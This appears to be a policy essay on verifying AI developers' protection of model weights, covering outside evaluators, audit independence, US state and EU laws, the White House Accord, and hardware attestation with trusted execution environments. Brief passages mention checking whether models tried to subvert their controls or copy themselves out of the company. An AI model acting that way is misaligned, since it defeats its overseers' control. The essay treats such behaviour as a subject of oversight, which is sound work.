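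These tasks concern how models behave and whether OpenAI would notice bad behaviour, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). None of them is an audit of weight security. OpenAI said the first assessments focus on alignment, meaning whether models do what their developers intend, and on safeguards during training and internal use.

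There is a small overlap. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* treats a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider threat. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models have attempted to subvert their controls during internal use, which would presumably include attempts to escape this way. But even if Apollo finds no such attempts, a criminal gang or a bribed engineer might still be able to steal the weights easily.

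Many researchers also thought the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that they would not have employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

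Employee-level access would not be enough to audit weight protection. If a company follows RAND's advice and keeps ordinary researchers away from the weights and the details of how they are protected, an evaluator with the same access could not see most of what Northgate needs. The September promises, as Zvi and Boise State Public Radio describe them, were about how much access evaluators would get and did not mention weights.

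Some of Apollo's terms would also be unsuitable. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical reasons, to protect intellectual property, or because sharing it would create a security risk. Apollo still has plenty to study when it examines a model's behaviour, but in an audit of weight protection the security exception could cover almost every important document. An agreement for such an audit would have to give auditors access to sensitive evidence while letting the company restrict how they see it. If the company still refused access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditors draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do.

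Apollo's rules on interviews are more workable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information in writing or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Under similar rules, Northgate could use an engineer's remark about an emergency account to decide which logs to read, and then publish a finding based on the logs.

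Brundage and colleagues expected the assurance level AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had roughly AAL-1 access: the model itself, its raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. The pilot with Redwood went deeper but lasted only three weeks. Apollo's four-month assignment, which draws on internal code, training data and interviews, is the closest of the three to AAL-2. Even if Apollo began on the day OpenAI signed, it would not finish until March 2027, and it will examine one kind of risk rather than the company as a whole.

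AAL-3 would require OpenAI to let auditors examine any system and interview anyone relevant. The November terms allow so much less that reaching AAL-3 by early 2027 now looks unrealistic. OpenAI and Anthropic have both had outsiders assess parts of their security, but neither has published enough about those assessments to show which AAL they would meet.

### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

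An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and so does an unpaid evaluator who needs the company's permission to see the next model. In June, METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its post on GPT-5.6 Sol that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. The disclosure helps readers judge the post, but they can't know what METR would have written without the approval process.

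The November agreements give Apollo more protection. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI still controls much of what the evaluators can investigate and gives each of them different terms. OpenAI has published some of its confidentiality and publication terms for outside testers.

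Brundage and colleagues propose several rules to make auditors more independent. Payment should never depend on the result. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company, and anyone moving between an auditor and a developer should have to wait before working on a related audit. Auditors should disclose their financial ties, and standard contracts should make it harder for a company to shop around for the most lenient auditor. Few people know enough about advanced AI to do this work, and waiting periods would exclude many of them because they have recently worked for a developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest hiring these people for narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor with no such ties.

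An auditor should also avoid relying on one client for much of its income. Under accountancy rules, a client often counts as too important once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. To keep a $1 million audit below 15% of its income, an auditor needs to earn at least $6.7 million a year. A specialist whose only clients were five AI developers paying equal fees would get 20% of its income from each. The paper therefore suggests that AI auditors may need a higher limit.

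This is less of a problem for weight security than for tests of a model's behaviour. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide evaluate the safety of the most advanced models full-time. Many more firms test ordinary computer networks, and they also work for other industries, so a large one can afford to lose an AI developer as a client. These firms would still need to learn how developers store, copy and run their models, which they could do by working with one of the specialist organisations.

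Stricter rules still leave the company choosing and paying its own auditor. The authors considered several other sources of money:

- insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk
- a fund that a regulator collects and distributes
- a levy on the whole industry
- large customers in regulated industries

They found little evidence about which alternative to payment by the audited company would work best and chose none, but wanted progress towards one by the end of 2026. At AAL-3, they would forbid such payment altogether. Insurers seem promising because they profit from accurate audits, although their policies may not cover harm to outsiders. A levy would avoid this gap, but someone would have to choose the auditors, and an industry body might prefer lenient ones.

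Under any of these arrangements, the public can't tell whether a particular auditor did careful work, because the evidence remains secret. The paper calls for an independent body to inspect the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for firms that audit companies on the US stock market. Its inspectors could repeat part of an audit with the same access and compare the results. For Northgate, they might draw a new sample of access requests and check whether its staff had missed any false reasons. The body could also withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A voluntary association could do some of this, but unless a law required developers to use an accredited auditor, a developer could ignore the association and hire one that had lost its accreditation.

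## The case for reporting to governments

A developer can turn an auditor away or hire a more lenient one, but it can't lawfully ignore an order from the state. Supporters of government reporting argue that a law could make every large developer disclose how it protects its weights, oblige officials to keep the answers secret, and punish any company that lied. Taxation already works roughly this way. A company shows the tax authority accounts it wouldn't show a rival, and prosecutors can charge it for falsifying them.

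Three American states and the European Union now have laws that deal with the security of model weights. The American laws do much less than this argument requires. They make developers publish a description of their security but let them remove the sensitive parts, and officials do not routinely receive the missing text in either California or Illinois. The EU's rules come closer to full disclosure.

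### What each law requires

California acted first, in September 2025, with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI laws, these developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders.

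SB 53 sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer that accurately described modest defences and kept to them would satisfy this clause. The act doesn't define "unreleased", so, as with OpenAI's framework, it is unclear whether the clause covers models already on sale. Elsewhere the act requires a developer to state a model's "release date" when making it available to customers, which suggests that the clause stops covering the weights on that day.

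New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter at first. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's summary, described an annual independent audit, whose report the developer would have published with redactions and submitted to the state's homeland security division. That division and the attorney general could also have asked for the developer's unredacted safety protocol, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces this version with one modelled on California's law, which has no such right of access. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its clause on weights, as listed in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, is almost identical to California's.

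New York gave enforcement to an agency with relevant experience. The state's Department of Financial Services has policed cybersecurity at financial companies for almost a decade, and it receives broad powers to write and enforce rules for AI developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The National Law Review expects the department to send AI developers detailed document requests, as it does to banks. If so, New York's officials may see much more than the published framework.

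Illinois passed the third law, SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says it follows the same template as the other two, and that its most notable addition is a mandatory annual audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, both the audit and the duty to publish a framework begin in 2028. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 also included annual audits, which a California State Assembly analysis shows starting in 2030, late enough for a profession of AI auditors to develop. The final act left them out.

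Two more California bills, both introduced in 2025, dealt with the people who check AI developers. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors with a way to report misconduct. A register would make it easier to find out who an auditor is but wouldn't give them access to anything.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and the hardware it runs on. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers a voluntary way to show compliance, and developers that don't sign it must satisfy the Act in some other way. A signatory must say which attackers its security is meant to stop, including outside criminals and insiders. It must also encrypt its weights and keep a register of every stored copy. The European Commission's AI Office receives the developer's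 framework and its report on each model unredacted, unless national security law requires redactions. Any public version is a summary, and the developer can leave out details that would weaken its security if published.

| Law | Duty concerning weights | Who receives the full text | What the developer can remove from the public version | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a description of its security | Nobody automatically; the developer keeps it for five years | Whatever it must withhold to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security | $1 million per violation |
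| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | The same | Depends on how the new regulator uses its powers | Sensitive details, with an explanation; the developer keeps the full records for five years | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2028) | The same, with an annual audit | The auditor | The same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU, AI Act and code | Name the attackers and apply listed protections | The AI Office | Details that would weaken security, and sensitive commercial information | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

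The New York entries rely on summaries from PRIA's *New York S 8828* for the redactions and BillTrack50 for the fines. The EU could fine a company with $20 billion in annual revenue up to $600 million, whereas California could fine it at most $1 million for a single violation.

### Following a security passage through SB 53

Suppose a developer's internal framework contains this passage: "The network that stores unreleased weights may send out at most 50 gigabytes a day. Security staff review every exception within 24 hours. Three exceptions are open, all at our Ohio site." At that rate, a thief would need 40 days to copy 2 terabytes of weights.

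SB 53 permits redactions that are "necessary" for one of the purposes in the table, and the developer makes that judgement first, before it publishes the framework. It could reasonably remove the 50-gigabyte figure and the location of the exceptions. The public would then read that a daily limit exists, that staff review exceptions within 24 hours, and that three exceptions are open.

The developer must also describe what kind of information it has removed and why, but only as far as the reason for secrecy allows. A good note would read "one daily limit and one location, removed to protect cybersecurity". A developer that preferred to say less could also remove the number of exceptions and write only "operational details, removed to protect cybersecurity". Readers could not then tell whether it had hidden a location or an embarrassing number of exceptions.

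California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under the act, gets no fuller version. Developers send it confidential summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, but these cover the catastrophic risks of using models inside the company and needn't mention the Ohio site. The developer must keep the unredacted passage for five years, which makes sense only if somebody may later demand it, but the act doesn't say who may do so or how. The attorney general would probably have to use general investigative powers or file a lawsuit.

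If the network in fact sent out 500 gigabytes a day, the developer would have broken the act both by failing to follow its own framework and by making a false statement about its compliance. Only the attorney general can sue, and a false statement made reasonably and in good faith carries no penalty. A vague framework is safer for the developer, because the attorney general would have a much harder case to prove if the developer had promised only "appropriate limits on outgoing data".

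Employees may be the state's best source of information. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents when they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the act and report it to the attorney general. A security engineer who had seen the true figure would probably qualify, and could use a state hotline. California's general whistleblower law still protects other staff. The engineer could also report a press release that made the same false claim, because SB 53 forbids materially false statements about compliance with the framework wherever the company makes them.

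Someone could still steal all of a model's weights without the state learning of it. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Illinois shortens the deadline to 72 hours but uses the same definition. The EU's code requires signatories to report a serious breach, including a theft of weights, within five days, even if no one has been hurt.

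### Auditors who see more than the state

Under the Illinois law, a private auditor reads the unredacted framework and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer can require the auditor to read it on the premises, and can restrict notes and copies. METR and Redwood accepted much the same conditions at OpenAI. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

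The auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviations, and assess its internal controls in detail. Within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends that copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general. If these officials ask for the report, they are entitled only to a redacted version. Legislators exempted any complete reports that officials hold from the state's freedom of information law, so they apparently expected officials to obtain some anyway, perhaps through lawsuits.

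An audit under SB 315 tests whether a company does what its framework describes. For the passage above, the auditor could compare network records with the 50-gigabyte limit and count the exceptions. But the law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether 50 gigabytes is low enough, or whether criminals could get in another way. It also gives auditors a right to "materials", but no explicit right to test the company's systems by attacking them. A developer with weak security could therefore pass every year, as long as it does what its framework describes.

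The audit could even lead companies to promise less, because each precise promise gives them another way to fail it. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at AAL-2 costs $1 million or more, so a company that skipped its first audit could pay no more in fines than the audit would have cost. But its reputation would suffer, and a second violation could cost $3 million. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the late start gives the field about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. Auditors could also use that time to agree on what a framework must contain for an audit to be useful.

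### Binding questions from the European Commission

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. That month it issued binding requests for information on security. Each request must state what information the Commission wants, why it wants it, and the deadline for replying. A developer that ignores a request, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, risks the fines in the table. The Commission must protect confidential information and trade secrets in the replies.

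A binding request lets an official choose which question a developer must answer, which a published framework doesn't. Habryka had no way to make Anthropic say publicly whether its cloud partners could extract the weights. The Commission could ask Anthropic the same question, and a contract with Amazon would be a poor excuse for not answering. It could also ask every large developer at once, so that a refusal by one company would stand out. Attackers would learn nothing from the companies' silence in public.

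But the reply is still the company's own account of its security, and a developer that has misunderstood its network can give a wrong answer in good faith. The threat of a fine gives companies a reason to investigate before they answer, but it works best at getting them to disclose facts they already know and would rather not admit. The Act also allows the Commission to examine a model or appoint independent experts to do so, but it describes this power mainly as access to the model, including its source code, which is less useful for checking who can enter a server room.

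### The unpublished American framework

The US federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine the most advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Semafor reported that the White House had talked to OpenAI and Anthropic about a framework for assessing models' cybersecurity risks but did not plan to publish the details. Developers are asked to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release.

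AI safety advocates criticised the secrecy. Semafor's columnist acknowledged that regulators don't use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars, but thought the government had little to hide so far because the science of testing models is young. The columnist thought the scheme mainly lets the government learn early what models can do. That knowledge could help it attack or defend computer networks, so it has reason to keep the findings private.

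Secrecy is easier to defend for some parts of the scheme than for others. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to do well on them, and a list of successful attacks would help criminals. Neither reason justifies hiding how many models officials have examined, which agency did the work, or what happens when a model does badly. The reported framework also concerns a model's ability to break into other people's computers, so a developer could do well under it even if its own model weights were poorly protected.

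### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement that OpenAI later cited when it admitted outside evaluators. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord asks each company for internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. The Accord creates no new legal duties. The White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

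As worded, the Accord's audit does not cover weight security. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text, under which the auditor assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". These controls monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to systems. Here "cybersecurity" means what a model might do to computers, since the sentence is about models' capabilities. The quoted text doesn't mention theft or weights. A company could ask its auditor to examine how it protects weights from theft, but the Accord doesn't require it to.

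Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set dates, which CNA reported from a White House statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", and announce a process for introducing the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

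The statement giving the new dates supports the narrow reading, because it again describes the auditor's subject as model safety. The dates also leave little time for an audit. An auditor hired on 31 December could start a month before the company had its minimum standards, and the board committee is due to meet by the same day the standards are due. At its first meeting, the committee could confirm that the company had appointed people and written rules, but it could hardly learn whether the rules worked.

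Some of the sharpest criticism has come from firms that sell audits. Desai, who heads the assessment firm Schellman, objected that the Accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai called for minimum qualifications, published methods and outside review of the assessors' work, and suggested accreditation where appropriate. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary tagged with the name of another audit firm, A-LIGN, also calls for rules, arguing that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut.

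Both firms could profit from the rules they propose, which is a reason to be sceptical of their remedy. Schellman already provides accredited AI assurance, and an accreditation requirement would keep out cheaper competitors, including perhaps the small research groups that know most about advanced models. But anyone can check the gap they describe by looking for a definition of "independent" in the Accord, which is only a page or two long. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also found that the Accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they may still fill the gap, though they would then be writing the rules for their own audits.

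### Can officials judge what they receive?

Full disclosure helps only if somebody in government can understand it. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) argues that most people able to evaluate advanced models work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs enter the private sector. This shortage is a serious problem for a government that wants to test models, but it matters less for weight security, where many of the questions concern passwords, networks, buildings and staff. Governments have long experience of protecting these. The officials RAND interviewed made clear that governments' intelligence agencies also know about attacks that no private auditor has heard of.

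However, the officials who receive the documents are mostly not the ones who know most about foreign spies. In California, reports go to an emergency office, and in Illinois, to an emergency management agency that also handles homeland security. In New York, they go to the financial regulator, which is probably the best prepared of the three. California officials may pass reports of serious incidents to the federal government, but a report of a theft comes too late for an intelligence agency to prevent it. A better arrangement would let state regulators show federal experts the details of a developer's defences before anything went wrong. But sharing those details more widely would also give attackers more places to steal them from, and intruders have broken into government systems before.

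### Political pressure and overlapping laws

Officials can be slow to use the powers they have. MultiState points out that in all three states only the elected attorney general can sue over a false framework. A large AI company may also be an important local employer. Legislators face pressure too, before a law passes. Only Illinois kept an audit requirement in its law, and the federal government has been hostile to state regulation of AI. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advises technology companies, knew of no federal challenge to California's or New York's law but thought the audit requirement might make Illinois's more vulnerable to one.

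The opposite worry is that officials will have too much power. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, written about the first version of the act, criticized that version for giving the state's executive agencies authority at the legislature's expense. A regulator that knew every developer's weaknesses could use them as leverage in an unrelated dispute. The federal government is also a customer of AI companies, which gives it another interest in what it finds. A contract between a developer and a federal agency could in principle override part of SB 53, which does not apply where the two strictly conflict.

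Companies also complain that each state adds its own rules. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a "patchwork". The complaint is weaker for weight security, because the three states use nearly the same clause and a developer could publish one framework for all of them. California and Illinois also allow a developer to comply by following an equivalent federal rule, if officials designate one. The differences between states matter more after an incident, when one company might have to meet deadlines of 72 hours, five days and 15 days.

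Overlapping laws can also make a redaction useless. If a developer removes its daily data limit from the California framework but leaves it in an audit report published in Illinois, a thief can read it there. The developer therefore needs to redact the same list of secrets from every published document, in every jurisdiction.

### What the public learns

A voter in California can't find out whether anyone in government has read a developer's unredacted security plan. SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risks and employees' complaints from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report that combines the details of incidents and leaves out companies' names. The report can omit thefts of model weights that caused no injury, so a report listing no thefts would be weak evidence that none had occurred.

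States could tell the public more without exposing any defences. A regulator could publish how many unredacted frameworks its staff had read, how many redactions they had challenged, and how often a developer had then withdrawn one. It could also confirm, for each company, that officials had compared the public version with the original and found it a fair summary. California's law requires none of this, so a regulator's annual report could currently look much the same whether or not its staff had read the unredacted frameworks.

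## The case for proof by hardware

When an auditor or an official checks a security claim in private, the public has to trust that person's word. Supporters of hardware attestation want to replace part of this trust with a calculation. Some processors can sign a statement about which software they are running. Anyone who receives the statement can check it without entering the developer's building or seeing the model's weights.

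The software runs in a protected area called a trusted execution environment (TEE), or secure enclave. The hardware encrypts the program's memory and blocks access from everything else on the machine, including the operating system, so someone who controls the rest of the machine should not be able to read the program's data. But a TEE protects malicious programs as well as trustworthy ones, so anyone sending a secret to a program in a TEE first needs to know which program it is. Attestation provides this information.

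### From a key in the chip to a key for the weights

Suppose a developer wants to run its model in a cloud company's data centre. It stores only an encrypted copy of the weights there and keeps the decryption key on a key server, a machine that releases keys under fixed rules. Drawing on the account in Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, the exchange goes roughly as follows:

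1. The manufacturer puts a unique secret number into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private key from it for signing statements, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but not to forge one.
2. As the machine starts, each layer of software measures the next one before handing over control. To measure a layer is to calculate its hash, the kind of fingerprint that auditors can also use to find copies of the weights.
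3. The key server sends the machine a new random number. The chip signs a report containing this number and the measurements, so a thief can't reuse an old report. The report also contains a temporary public key that the TEE created when it started.
4. The key server checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurements with the hashes that the developer has approved.
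5. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the decryption key with the TEE's temporary public key and sends it. Only the TEE can open this message and decrypt the weights. If any measurement differs, the key server sends nothing.

Many servers combine the measurements from step 2 into a single number. If *s*ₖ is the software in layer *k* and H is the hash function, the running total after that layer is

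*m*ₖ = H(*m*ₖ₋₁, H(*s*ₖ)).

Each total depends on the one before it, so a thief who replaces the operating system also changes the final number, even if every layer above it stays the same.

A published hash means little to an outsider who doesn't know what software produced it. Trask and colleagues therefore recommend reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the public source code gets the same program and the same hash. If the developer published the hash of a different program, a single honest person who repeated the build could expose the mismatch. This doesn't work for the lowest layers, such as the chip's firmware, because AMD and Intel keep that code secret. Users have to trust these companies about that code, but they already trust them to certify the chips.

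### Weights in a cloud company's data centre

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular), applies this method to model weights. In its design, the weights stay encrypted everywhere except inside a TEE, where a small program called a loader decrypts them, runs the model and returns the answers. The developer and the cloud company can both read the loader's source code, since either might suspect the other of adding a way to steal data.

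The security of this design depends heavily on where the key server runs:

| Location of the key server | Advantage | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's own key service | Easiest to set up | The cloud company, or a thief who takes over the developer's administrator account, could change the rule about who receives the key |
| A machine that the developer owns | The cloud company can't change the rule | The developer has to build a secure key server and protect its connection to the data centre |
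| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves the protected area | Hard to build, partly because some TEEs have no permanent storage |

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 effectively mean that the key server must run inside the TEE. They also want the server to log each use of the key, and suggest keeping the server offline except when someone needs to load a particularly risky model. If nobody at the developer could edit the log, it could contribute to the tamper-evident records that an AAL-4 audit calls for.

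Models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs) or other specialised chips, which are separate from a server's main processor. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes NVIDIA's H100 as the first GPU with its own protected mode. The main processor still handles the weights before they reach the GPU, so it needs a trusted execution environment (TEE) too. Many developers also use AI chips that lack a protected mode.

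Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (June 2025) explained that methods for sharing encrypted memory with AI chips were not yet well established. In the meantime, the company would rely on cloud companies to secure their buildings and the hypervisor, the software that divides a server among customers. Five months later, Habryka and Anthropic employees were arguing about whether cloud staff deserved that trust. Anthropic described its June work as early research and declined to predict what it would become, so the post doesn't show how the company now runs Claude.

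Others have deployed similar systems. The *Confidential Computing Primer* from the AI developer Cohere describes a company product that runs models inside a TEE and uses an Intel service to check the reports. NVIDIA has published a design for running a developer's model on a customer's own machines without revealing the weights to the customer. These products also appeal to customers who want to keep their questions private, so developers may adopt TEEs for commercial reasons even if nobody requires them to prove anything about their weights.

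In the basic design, only the developer's key server checks the signed report, so outsiders have to take the developer's word that the check took place. Anthropic said it was exploring having other parties check the code and run independent key servers. If the invented auditor Northgate ran one, it could refuse to release the key to unapproved software and would know each time a machine requested it. Northgate could then check this part of the developer's claim every day instead of once a year.

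### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple already runs a large system whose software outsiders can inspect. The system, Private Cloud Compute, handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple built it to protect customers' data, not model weights, but it uses the same kind of attestation. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that researchers can examine a phone's hardware and software, and that the company wanted its servers to offer comparable guarantees.

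In an announcement quoted by Willison (2024), Apple promised to publish every version of the server software it puts into service. A customer's device sends data only to a server that can attest to running publicly listed software. Apple records the versions in a log that it can add to but can't alter without detection. If Apple ran an unlisted version, customers' devices should not send data to the servers running it. If it listed a version that spied on people, researchers could find the evidence in the log.

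Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the tools the company gives researchers. With a suitable Mac, anyone can download a release, start it in a simulated server, run demonstration models on it and modify the software to see how it behaves. They can also check that the log is consistent. None of this requires access to Apple's data centres.

The security firm Trail of Bits praised parts of the design but saw a limit to what attestation could guarantee. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) points out that Apple effectively owns the keys behind the signed reports. Customers have to trust Apple not to certify a machine that signs false reports. An AI developer that rents NVIDIA chips from Amazon is in a better position, because the company that runs the machines didn't make the chips. Trask and colleagues argue that such a cloud company would have to collude with the manufacturer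 to defeat the system, as long as the chip's secrets stay safe.

Apple's example suggests that an AI developer could publish its loader without publishing a diagram of its network. Customers' software could then check a server's report before sending that server a question, as Apple's devices do. Customers would learn that the server answering them was running a loader that researchers had examined, but they would learn nothing about the developer's other servers.

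### What a valid report proves

A valid report establishes that a particular chip was running particular software when it signed. Developers will often want to claim more than this:

| Claim | Does a valid report establish it? |
|---|---|
| This chip is running the approved software now | Yes, if the report is fresh, the signing keys are safe and nobody has tampered with the chip |
| The software can't leak the weights | No. People have to examine the source code, and they may miss a flaw |
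| The software is running the model that the developer names | Only if the report also covers a hash of the weights, since one loader can run many models |
| No other copy of the weights exists | No. The report covers one machine |
| Nobody has tampered with the chip | No. Someone who extracted its secret could sign false reports |

The chance that other copies of the weights exist matters most for a claim about theft. Unless the developer also trains the model inside a TEE, unencrypted weights exist before the protected system receives them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic limited their paper to running finished models and warned that an insecure backup could defeat the protection entirely. An auditor would still have to search the developer's storage for forgotten copies.

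The developer also has to keep maintaining the software. If researchers find a flaw in version 7 of the loader, the developer has to release version 8 and remove version 7's hash from the approved list. Otherwise a thief could start the old version, which would still produce a valid report and receive the key. A thief could also keep stolen encrypted weights in the hope of breaking the encryption or obtaining the key years later.

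Researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated some TEEs. The makers reply that their products have a narrower purpose. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says that its system protects against administrators who try to read a program's memory and thieves who copy unencrypted weights from a disk. It says the system does not protect against physical attacks, side channels (leaks through clues such as timing), flaws in the software that runs the model, or a compromised administrator of the keys. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, likewise aims to make attacks uneconomic rather than impossible.

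This reply is reasonable if the main worry is a remote hacker or a curious administrator. It is less reassuring about the cloud staff in Habryka's scenario, who may be able to open the machines. RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5 also include a TEE with protection against physical attack. By NVIDIA's description, its system would need additional physical protection to meet them.

### Tying a claim to an exact configuration

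A signed report is also useful because it identifies exactly what was checked. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) argue that claims about AI systems often don't do this. Reports of flaws in ordinary software list the affected versions, but a claim about an AI service usually gives only the model's name, which may stay the same when the company changes the weights, filters, instructions or servers.

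Ristea and Mavroudis define a stable reference mathematically. Let *i* be a name, let *C* be the set of times, places and users for which a claim should hold, and let *r*(*i*; *c*) be the configuration that the name leads to in case *c*. The name is stable if there is one configuration *s* such that

*r*(*i*; *c*) = *s* for every *c* in *C*.

They call a claim "bound" if its name is stable in this sense and leads to an actual configuration. An unbound claim may have been true of the system somebody tested, but later readers can't tell whether they are using the same system.

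Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether existing labels were stable by collecting 69,600 responses from OpenAI between March and May 2026. They used six model names, four of which included a date and supposedly referred to a fixed version. Each response carried a "system fingerprint", a label that OpenAI had told developers to watch for signs of change. The researchers always sent the same prompt with the same settings, but the number of different fingerprints ranged from 37 for the steadiest name to 223 for the least steady. Even the steadiest name's most common fingerprint appeared in only 18.8% of its responses.

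These results show that an auditor couldn't use the fingerprint to establish that a system was still the one it had examined. OpenAI didn't necessarily change a model's weights 223 times. The company hasn't publicly documented exactly what the fingerprint covers, and a different server might be enough to change it.

Claims about weight protection have the same problem. "Our models run inside TEEs" could refer to one data centre last spring or to every server today. A bound version would give the loader's hash, the chip's firmware version, the key server's rules, the sites and the date. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips for running a model, and 9,700 send matching reports. The other 300 might be switched off, or might be running ordinary software with unencrypted weights. Nobody can tell which from the reports, so somebody has to account for the missing chips.

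Anthropic's design keeps the trusted loader small, which partly answers developers who might object that they change their software too often for this to be practical. Most of the server's software stays outside the TEE, where engineers can change it without changing the loader's hash. But a claim tied only to the loader doesn't cover filters that run elsewhere. Ristea and Mavroudis also point out that attesting to a complete AI service at commercial scale would take a lot of engineering, and that outsiders would need the company's cooperation to do it.

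### Testing a model without receiving a copy

TEEs could also help outside testers examine a model closely. A developer doesn't want to give testers the model's weights, and the testers may not want to give the developer their questions, which could end up in the model's training data by accident or on purpose. Contracts can forbid these leaks but can't prevent them. Advocates of mutual privacy conclude that each side has reason to refuse the most informative tests unless a neutral system keeps both the weights and the questions secret. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) adds that such systems could make outside scrutiny routine, whereas existing methods may require a secure building or tight limits on what testers can ask.

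In 2024 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) and the nonprofit OpenMined tried this on a small scale. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how they set up a TEE with an H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud. Each side first supplied a made-up substitute for its secret, so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the real secret. Both sides then approved the code, sent their files to the TEE over encrypted connections, and shut the TEE down once it had returned the results.

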